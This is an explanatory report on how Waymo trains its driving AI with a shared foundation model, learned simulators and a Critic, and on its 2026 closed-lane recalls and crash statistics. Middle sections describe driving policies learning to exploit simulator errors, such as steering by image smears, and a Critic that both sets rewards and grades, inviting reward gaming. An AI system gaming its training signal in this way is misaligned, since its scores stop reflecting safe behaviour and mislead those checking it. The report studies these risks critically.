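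All three derive from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings fast enough for split-second decisions. Its vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, helps with unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead but the lanes beside it are clear, and this model signals that the car should turn round or take another route. The network's world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

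The network passes information internally as embeddings, long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader. The model also produces explicit lists of objects, their properties and the lanes around them. These explicit lists reduce the computation needed for simulation and make it easier to check a path or calculate a reward, since a program can work out the distance to a cyclist directly from two positions.

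Waymo first adapts the foundation model to each of the three roles. The resulting "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre, so Waymo distils each into a smaller "student" by training it to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Suppose a teacher gives a 70 per cent probability to slowing down, 25 per cent to moving over and 5 per cent to keeping speed. The student can learn from these figures that moving over was also reasonable, which a recording of a human who slowed down would not show. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

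Small simulators are especially important for reinforcement learning. *OPTED* (2026), a study of training methods that use less compute, gives two reasons why this kind of training uses so much: it takes a very large number of steps, and the simulator has to generate new sensor images at every step.

### One training step in the inner loop

Waymo calls reinforcement learning in simulation its inner loop. It does not name the algorithm, so the update in this example uses Alpamayo-R1's method, which compares several attempts at the same scene. The rewards in the example are invented.

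1. The Simulator creates a motorway scene in which another car suddenly cuts across three lanes towards the robotaxi, and generates the sensor readings.
2. The Driver brakes gently. The Simulator moves the robotaxi accordingly, lets the surrounding traffic react, and generates the next readings. This repeats for several seconds.
3. The attempt earns 3 for progress and loses 4 for passing too close to the other car, for a return of −1. In a second attempt the Driver brakes earlier and harder. It earns 2.5 for progress and loses 0.5 for discomfort, for a return of 2.
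4. The average return is 0.5, so the advantages are −1.5 and 1.5. The update makes the early braking more likely and the late braking less likely.

Waymo writes that the Simulator and the Critic power this loop, and that the explicit object lists provide "verifiable" feedback for it. The reward therefore probably combines exact measurements, such as distances, with learned judgements, such as how comfortable the braking felt. A Waymo job advertisement, *2026 Summer Intern, PhD, Software Engineer, DUE*, supports this reading by describing an evaluation team that uses machine-learned metrics and reward functions to analyse driving.

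### One road event in the outer loop

The outer loop starts with real driving. Suppose a robotaxi waits behind a parked delivery van, then pulls out too late and forces an oncoming car to slow down.

1. A student version of the Critic goes through the driving logs and flags the event. Complaints from riders and residents can also bring an event to Waymo's attention.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situation, such as staying behind the van until the oncoming car has passed, and adds it to the training data.
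3. The retrained Driver faces the situation in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

As in DAgger, the policy is trained on better responses to situations that its own driving led to. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage.

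The loop can't correct an event that nobody flags, and a correction that works in simulation may not work on the road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering construction zones after a fix, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### The onboard validation layer

Waymo's August post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, describes a separate system in the car that checks every path the Driver's network proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, this system acts as a "hard backstop".

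Such a check can be simpler than planning, because it only has to recognise a bad path, not find a good one. But Waymo's layer uses more than fixed rules. The company calls it "AI-based" and writes that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, without explaining what they do there. Even if it enforces hard constraints, the layer has to predict things such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and a learned prediction can be wrong. Waymo also doesn't describe what the car does after the layer rejects a path. Stopping is not always safe, for instance on a level crossing.

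Three other things are not public:

- **The reward function.** Nobody outside Waymo can apply Knox and colleagues' checks to it, or work out what crash rate it would tolerate.
- **The share of training that is reinforcement learning.** In a set of conference slides, Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, mentions only "multi-stage training". Waymo's 2022 study combined imitation with reinforcement learning, but that was a research policy, and the current Driver may use a very different mixture.
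- **The validation layer's failure rate.** Waymo has not published how often the layer passes a dangerous path or blocks a safe one.

### Three components from one model

The August post presents the Critic as protection against a Driver that is "grading its own homework". A separate evaluation network does help, because Waymo trains it for a different task, but the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all start from the same foundation model. If that model tends to mistake a fallen cable for a shadow, the Driver might drive over the cable, the Critic might not flag the error in the log, and the Simulator might never generate a realistic cable for training.

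The Critic also seems to have two conflicting jobs, training the Driver and testing it. If the Critic helps to set the reward, training pushes the Driver towards whatever the Critic scores highly, including any behaviour it scores highly by mistake. A good test score from the same Critic is then weaker evidence of good driving. Alpamayo-R1 had this problem with its reasoning score. Waymo could reduce the problem by testing new versions with a separate Critic from the one used in training, but has not said whether it does.

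The validation layer may share blind spots too. Waymo calls it independent, yet the December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the world decoder, which also proposes the paths. The layer therefore seems to get at least some of its information from the system it checks. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, acknowledges this weakness in its own, much simpler safety filter. The filter relies on what the driving model detects ahead, so it can approve a path towards an object that the model failed to detect.

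A second check can lose most of its benefit if its failures overlap even slightly with those of the first system. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 km, and the validation layer misses 1 per cent of dangerous paths (both figures invented). If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million km. Now suppose a fifth of the dangerous paths come from objects that neither system detects. The layer misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, or 20.8 per cent in total, so a dangerous path gets through about every 480,000 km.

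The real overlap may be limited. Fog can blind a camera without affecting radar much, so an object that one sensor misses may still show up on another. The validation layer may also have its own perception, which Waymo hasn't described. In June 2026 the company added another benchmark, ReD, which simulates a careful human driver. Servan (2026) explains in *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* that Waymo compares its robotaxis' reactions with this driver's.

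The strongest check is the crash record, which comes from outside the foundation model and includes crashes that followed driving the Critic would not have flagged. Waymo (2026) reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. That makes a large, common blind spot unlikely, but there could still be a rare one.

### How a policy can exploit its simulator

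In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, a new generator for its simulations. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the simulated robotaxi down a different route from the recorded one. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. It generates camera and lidar data for events that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo did not mention radar data in the announcement, although its cars also use radar.

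RAD had to keep its simulated car near the recorded route, because reconstructed images get worse farther away. Waymo says its model stays realistic on completely new routes, because it generates whatever the recording doesn't show. But a generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong. If the model shows an empty pavement where there was really a bus stop, the Driver practises on an inaccurate version of the street. Simulations of a tornado or an elephant are also hard to check, because there is little real driving data to compare them with.

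Random errors of this kind mostly waste training, but systematic errors are more dangerous because reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the return. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit a learned simulator's inaccuracies and choose actions that look optimal in simulation but fail in reality.

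*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem at the driver-assistance company comma.ai. The company's simulator warps a recorded image to show the view from a slightly different position. The warping leaves smears and gaps, which get worse the farther the simulated car is from the recorded path. The correct action during training is usually to steer back towards that path, so the policy could learn to steer by the smears instead of the lane, which the researchers call "cheating". Real camera images have no such smears, so this skill would be useless on a road. The policy learned by imitation, without a reward, so the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

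Comma.ai also built a learned simulator, which avoids the warping but has errors of its own. When Goff and colleagues set it to move the car half a metre sideways, the car moved less than that in the images, on average over 1,500 simulations. Steering would therefore have too little effect when a policy was trained there. Comma.ai has still used policies trained in such simulators in a driver-assistance product, so a simulator can be useful without being exact, at least when a human driver can take over.

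Testing in the same simulator would not reveal such faults. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in a learned simulator made a driving network safer in 1,000 test scenes. The scenes were new to the network, but the same type of simulator generated them, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors might also have scored well.

Real driving is a better test if there is enough of it. The blog kashyap7x describes a policy trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on generated near misses, which drove 200 km in Shanghai without human intervention. A car that needed help once every 100 km on average would have about a one-in-seven chance of driving 200 km without it.

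### Waabi's paired tests

Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show its model "embodies the highest level of realism to date", but it has published no figure. Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, reports a realism score of 99.7 per cent in *Simulator realism* (2025) and explains the method behind it.

Urtasun defines realism by how the vehicle drives, and the look of the images doesn't count. One common approach compares overall statistics, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard in simulation and on the road. Urtasun objects that the totals can match for the wrong reasons. The simulated truck might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, and the real one for scraps of tyre on a motorway. Waabi therefore compares individual drives:

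1. A real truck drives through a situation, and Waabi records it.
2. Waabi reconstructs the situation in its simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light.
3. The same version of the driving software drives through the reconstruction in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds.
4. Waabi measures the distance between the real path and the simulated one.

The score is

realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

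A score of 99.7 therefore means an average relative distance of 0.3 per cent. Urtasun doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.5 metres from its real position. That hardly matters if the error is along the road, but an error to the side could put the truck in the next lane.

The average could also hide a few large failures. If 995 of 1,000 tests scored 99.9 and the other five scored 60, the average would still be 99.7. Waabi doesn't give the number of tests or the worst result. Its five published examples score between 99.0 and 99.8, and all show routine manoeuvres: changing lanes, making room for merging traffic and taking an exit. Nobody can safely stage a real near miss with a truck to compare with the simulation, so paired tests provide the least evidence about dangerous situations, where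 simulation is most needed.

A high score also applies only to the software version that was tested. Further reinforcement learning can lead a policy into situations that the old version never reached, including ones where the simulator is wrong. For a similar reason, KataGo's self-play did not reveal the problem with ring positions. Waabi would need to repeat the tests with each new version.

Waabi claims more from the score than this evidence supports. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company says its simulation is accurate enough to prove its trucks safe without driving them for miles on real roads. Still, paired tests are better evidence than realistic-looking videos, and Urtasun is right to call for every developer to publish such a figure. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, makes a similar distinction in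 evaluating the learned simulator that XPeng uses for reinforcement learning. It measures separately how closely the images match a real place, whether they are consistent with one another, and whether driving policies behave in the simulator as they do in reality.

Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes another attempt to narrow the gap between simulation and real driving. A real truck drives on a test track while the simulator inserts virtual traffic into its sensor readings, so the brakes, tyres and computer are real and only the other road users are simulated.

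Outside experts remain sceptical of relying on simulated data. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University objects that generated training data means "AI talking to AI" and asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the American road safety regulator, says that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models will lead to deaths. Waymo's driverless mileage provides some ground truth because it can reveal errors in the simulator, but only after a new version of the Driver is on the road.

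### The argument over end-to-end networks

In its August post, Waymo also criticises its competitors' designs, arguing that a pure end-to-end network, which goes straight from camera images to steering commands, risks failures that nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice-president who wrote the post, told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo has not published the tests behind this conclusion. Thirumalai added that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't simply retry after a mistake. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with 15 years of testing.

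Tesla argues the opposite. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argues that training one network from sensors to controls optimises the whole system together. He says that a driver who steers round a puddle into an empty oncoming lane is making a value judgement, and that such judgements are easier to learn from human driving than to write as rules. He also disputes that such a network has to be a black box, since Tesla has built tools to interpret and test it.

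Tesla has been more specific than Waymo about some of its reinforcement learning, though neither company has published its reward function. The release notes for version 14.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. To improve the car's response to small animals, Tesla trained on harder examples and added rewards for "proactive safety". For complex traffic lights, it used difficult cases collected from customers' cars.

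Version 15 followed in November 2026. Tesla says it cuts the rate of critical interventions, in which a human has to step in, by a factor of 25. But Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no starting figure, so the claim can't be converted into a rate per mile.

Wayve, a British company, wants to supply one general driving network to many carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that no known technology handles unfamiliar situations better than deep learning. Wayve's early prototypes used reinforcement learning, and Kendall says the first demonstration system learned to drive in a day. Wayve's system can work with a wide range of sensors, according to Reuters, whereas Tesla insists on cameras alone.

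| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Foundation model with explicit object lists, plus a validation layer | One end-to-end network | One end-to-end network for many makes of car |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar, with detailed maps | Cameras | Depends on the carmaker |
| Reinforcement learning | In simulation, with the Critic | A stage of training, with hard cases from customers' cars | Used in the first prototypes |
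| Human backup | None in the car | A driver who must watch the road, in customers' cars | A driver, in the consumer cars planned for 2027 |

Waymo's and Tesla's designs are more similar than they appear from the argument. Waymo's December post says the company can train its foundation model end to end, which is the advantage Elluswamy claims for Tesla. The main software difference is that Waymo's model must also produce explicit lists of objects and lanes, and a second system checks the path before the car follows it. PlusAI's trucks have a similar check. Such checks let a company use a learned planner without trusting it completely.

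Waymo has much stronger evidence than Tesla that its complete system works without a driver. But its cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps, service areas and validation layer, so their crash record can't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo could estimate this by simulating the paths the layer has blocked and counting how many would have ended in a crash.

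## Waymo's closed-lane failures of 2026

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes and construction zones at least 24 times. None of these entries caused a collision or an injury. They led to a recall in June but continued after the fix, leading to a ban from California's freeways and another recall in November. Waymo has given regulators much less information about the causes than about the incidents themselves.

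### Thirteen entries in April and May

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first times its robotaxis entered closed construction zones. Manufacturers send this form to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, when they recall a product. The first robotaxi drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Road crews had planned all these closures. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving while the company improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. According to The American Bazaar (2026), this restriction applied only to Phoenix.

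On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes where crews were working. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) describes a couple's ride that month in a robotaxi that sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. On 19 May, the committee stopped freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. The form's stated reason for that decision is "these and other events", so there may have been more than the thirteen it lists.

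### The June recall and the return to freeways

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars, all of which had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns all the cars and can send them new software, so such a recall doesn't require taking them to a garage.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, started to return cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated them all by 29 June. The update helped cars recognize construction zones better and gave these zones higher priority relative to other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones more reliably and to let remote staff give more help to cars that had entered one.

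### Eleven more entries and the California ban

The published accounts list no further entries into closed lanes for the first 14 weeks after the return. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

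California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents that the DMV cited. Three robotaxis had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in every lane. The DMV concluded that the cars were still a danger despite Waymo's earlier corrections. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

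The dates of these incidents are not entirely clear. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts the Burlingame entries on 5 November, but the recall filing, as Rivers and Wilkins report it, lists three entries on 9 November. These may be two separate groups of three cars, or one of the dates may be wrong. By the filing's dates, at least three entries came after the 6 November update.

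On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Rivers puts each recall at 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 cars, but that is the figure on the June form.

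Waymo completed its fix for hand signals on 6 November, but as of 30 November it had none for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways. A Waymo spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and argued that the company's data show it is making roads safer.

### What Waymo has said about the cause

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on the June form, even in the amended version of 2 July. In describing the defect, it wrote that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both, but it did not specify which fault applied to which entry. Wilkins quotes the November filing's description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but those words do not explain the behaviour.

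The two faults can also combine. Suppose a truck brakes hard in front of a robotaxi, and the only way round it is a lane that may be closed. The planner gives staying behind the truck a cost H and entering a closed lane a cost C, and it estimates the probability that the lane is closed as p. It will enter the lane if

p × C < H

With H = 10 and C = 20 (invented values), the car enters whenever its estimated probability of a closure is below 50 per cent. Doubling C to 40 lowers the threshold to 25 per cent, but a car that detects the cones and estimates only a 20 per cent chance of a closure will still enter. Raising the priority of closures therefore can't fully make up for poor recognition. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such risks.

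There are at least four possible explanations for the entries, each of which would leave different traces in the car's records:

| Possible cause | What points to it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The car missed a sign or cone | Cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs | The camera recording shows the sign, but the car's list of objects does not include it |
| The map was out of date | Crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance | The closure is missing from the map, and the car stays out when engineers replay the drive with a corrected map |
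| The car misjudged what the cones meant | Bay Area cars drove between cones | The list of objects includes the cones, but the car still treats the lane as open |
| The planner kept going | Waymo says the cars gave priority to other hazards | The car treats the lane as closed but scores entering it above the alternatives |

Waymo is well placed to check these possible causes, because its model produces explicit lists of objects and lanes, and its Simulator can replay a drive with one detail changed. For example, if the car stays out of the lane when the truck is removed, the conflict between hazards probably mattered. The records should also show why the onboard validation layer let the car continue. The June fix does not help identify the cause, because it changed recognition, priorities and the handling of planned closures together.

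No published evidence ties the fault to reinforcement learning, which Waymo does not mention in the June form or in its November statement. A badly balanced reward could train a planner to give more weight to avoiding a braking truck than to staying out of a closed lane. Priorities that engineers set by hand could cause the same fault, as could imitation of human drivers who seldom met a closure. Waymo could test for a link by running versions of the Driver from before and after reinforcement learning through the same reconstructed closures.

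### School buses, floods and hand signals

Waymo has filed at least six recalls since the start of 2025. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered older software that could drive cars into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo filed that recall six months after releasing the replacement software.

| Filed | Cars | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
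| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software update |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Moved off again while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | Software update, now under investigation |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop | Limits on driving in bad weather and new map data, with a software fix to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
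| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a fix still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | Software update |

The flooding recall gives some support to the explanation that the planner kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026), Waymo writes that a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. In such a case the car detects the hazard but responds wrongly. This does not prove that the same thing happened with closed lanes, but it means better detection alone might not solve the problem.

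In the school-bus recall, the cars often stopped correctly but moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that set off before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. In the same form, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, so that aim may have conflicted with waiting for the bus here as well.

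The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a robotaxi was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the car has to remember it. A policy that used only its latest observation would lose the instruction once the officer was hidden. Waymo hasn't said whether this kind of failure caused the collision.

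### Cruise's car that moved again after a crash

The most serious case of a robotaxi moving again too early involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres while she was trapped underneath.

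The car was following a rule meant to clear the road after a minor crash, but it had misjudged what had happened. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the DMV found that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

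Waymo's closed-lane entries harmed nobody, so their outcome was much less serious than Cruise's. But in both cases the danger was to people whom a check for obstacles ahead would not reveal, someone under the car in Cruise's case and workers farther along a closed lane in Waymo's.

### When a fix does not hold

The thirteen entries before the June fix took place over 38 days, and the eleven after it over 40 days. This does not show that the fix was useless, because the fleet was larger in autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving in Phoenix for part of the spring. Waymo has not published how many closures the cars passed in each period or how many they handled correctly, which one would need to compare the two periods.

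The 14 weeks without a reported entry are hard to interpret for the same reason. The fix may have worked on the closures that prompted it and failed on others. Similarly, after KataGo's developer trained it on known ring attacks, new adversaries attacked with larger rings. Nobody was trying to trick Waymo's cars, but road crews set up closures in many ways, and a fleet that drives enough will eventually meet a layout the engineers did not test.

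Waymo's school-bus fix may have failed too. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

A second failure after a fix should lower confidence in both the driving software and the tests used to approve the fix. The team presumably tested the June update in simulation and judged it good enough before returning the cars to freeways. If so, either the simulated closures differed from real ones in some important way, or the simulation included too few kinds of closure. An engineer would want to know which, because another update tested the same way could have the same problem.

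### A closed lane is not an object

A car can detect a cone by its shape, but no single shape marks a closed lane. Cones may close a lane, separate two open ones or guide traffic across the usual markings. The driver has to work out their purpose from how they are arranged, the signs before them and what other drivers are doing. A closed ramp may look completely open apart from the sign beside it.

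American guidance allows gaps of up to 130 feet (40 metres) between cones along a straight closure where the speed limit is 65 mph. A car can therefore pass between two cones without coming near either. A check that looked only for collisions would not flag this path.

None of the 24 entries caused a collision, so a reward function that penalised only crashes, red-light violations and leaving the road would have scored them all as good driving. Cars that kept moving would also have earned points for progress. To train a policy to avoid closures, designers need a penalty for entering a closed lane and a simulator that records which lanes are closed. This is easy for closures that the simulator creates itself. For recorded streets, a person or another model has to judge which lanes are closed, and may make the same mistake as the car.

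Real closures are common, but unusual ones are rare, and engineers could not judge whether they had enough examples by counting cones in the training data. A policy might learn less about a ramp with one badly placed sign from a thousand recordings of neat, well-lit closures than from a few recordings of similar ramps.

### Nowhere safe to stop

On a slow street, a robotaxi that can't work out how to proceed can often stop and contact remote staff for help, which may annoy other drivers but is usually safe. On a freeway, a driver following at 65 mph needs about 100 metres to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and firm braking. A robotaxi that stops in a moving lane because it can't interpret some cones could therefore cause a rear-end collision.

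The alternatives also carry risks. Changing lanes requires a gap in the traffic, and the shoulder may be narrow, blocked or full of construction equipment. The closed lane may seem the safest option if the car gives little weight to the people working farther along it. Waymo's description of the June defect, which refers to other hazards, is consistent with such a choice.

Slowing down is probably the right response once a car is inside a construction zone, because it gives workers and the car more time to react. The June update added this response and more remote help. But these measures only limit the damage after a car has entered, and a car at freeway speed can travel a long way before a remote worker understands the scene.

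Waymo chose to keep its cars off all freeways while it works on a fix because every freeway is on the map, so it can enforce the restriction reliably. Excluding only closed lanes from the operational design domain would depend on the car recognising a closed lane, which is the skill it lacked. The interim measures for flooding also limited when and where the cars could drive.

### One driver in 4,488 cars

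In the June form, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect. Every car ran software with the same fault, whereas in a conventional recall only some of the cars may contain the faulty part.

Shared software makes errors cluster. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a confusing closure, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of driving into it. On average one will enter, and the chance of seven or more doing so is less than one in 10,000. Suppose instead that 100 robotaxis run the same software, which misreads one closure in a hundred. Nearly all of them may pass 99 closures correctly and then drive into the hundredth. Their average error rate is still 1 per cent, but nearly all the errors endanger workers at the same construction site.

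The seven entries on 18 May look more like the second case, as do the five on 19 April. Real robotaxis would not all behave identically, because traffic and viewing angles differ. Waymo also does not say whether all seven cars entered at the same place or how many others passed safely. Still, the thirteen entries in April and May fell on only three dates, so the number of entries overstates how many independent tests the software failed.

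A shared driver also has advantages. Waymo could stop freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries and update every recalled car within two weeks, which no authority could do with thousands of human drivers. Waymo can also keep other cars from repeating one car's mistake if it detects the mistake and blocks the location before they arrive. It has not published the times of the seven entries, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a chance to do this on 18 May.

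## Measuring how safe a self-driving car is

None of Waymo's 24 entries into closed lanes caused a crash, so its crash statistics don't include them. Crash statistics are still the most direct evidence of how safe a driverless car is, because they count harm to people. But the worst crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before an absence of deaths is good evidence of safety, and its software changes during that time. Researchers therefore also search for failures in simulation, where they can make dangerous situations common.

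### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car causes a death with probability R in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Rn)

If this chance is very small and the car has in fact caused no deaths, its true rate is probably below R. To exclude R at confidence C, the chance must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an Engineering.com article, reports the best-known estimate of the test-driving needed, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Driving to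 Safety*, the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million. Even then, the test only shows that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is 20 per cent better takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, average drivers would cause 54.5 deaths and the better car 43.6. Chance typically moves the better car's figure by its square root, 6.6, so a gap of 10.9 is only just convincing.

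*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because the formula above does not use a bell curve.

### What a software update does to the evidence

These miles are evidence about the version of the software that drove them. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles without a death, then installs a new version and drives another 10 million, also without a death. The last 10 million miles alone rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Counting the earlier miles as well means assuming that the update did not make the driving more dangerous, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

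Waymo pools data from all its software versions on its safety site. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool different systems, and that splitting the data would make each comparison weaker. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is less useful for judging the newest version.

Injuries show how safe a car is sooner than deaths do, because they are much more common. Over 10 million miles, there would be about 7 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and 38 at the human rate, so a software version as bad as human drivers would be noticed quickly. A rise from 7 crashes to 9 would be hard to tell from chance, even though it would mean many more injuries over a whole year.

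### Waymo's figures to June 2026

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's safety site applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The intervals in this table follow from Waymo's crash counts by the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, if the human benchmark is taken as exact:

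| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Its interval is wide because there were so few Waymo crashes, but even the lower end is a large reduction.

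The benchmark is based on police records and traffic counts from the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Crashes count regardless of fault, including those where another driver hits a Waymo car at a red light.

The number of injury crashes also needs adjusting, because people fail to report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Dividing the recorded number by 0.68 corrects for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent. The adjustment has a larger effect on the figure Waymo announced in September, that at least 841 people had avoided injury, which would otherwise be about 510. Some adjustment is clearly right, but Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that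 it has no simple way to calculate the uncertainty. The other two outcomes are not adjusted this way and show reductions at least as large.

A comparison can also go wrong by mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi fleet's figures count its own crashed vehicles, so the human figure must count crashed vehicles too. In 2022 the American rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1, which counts crashes, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would look much worse than that baseline.

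The reductions vary a good deal by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
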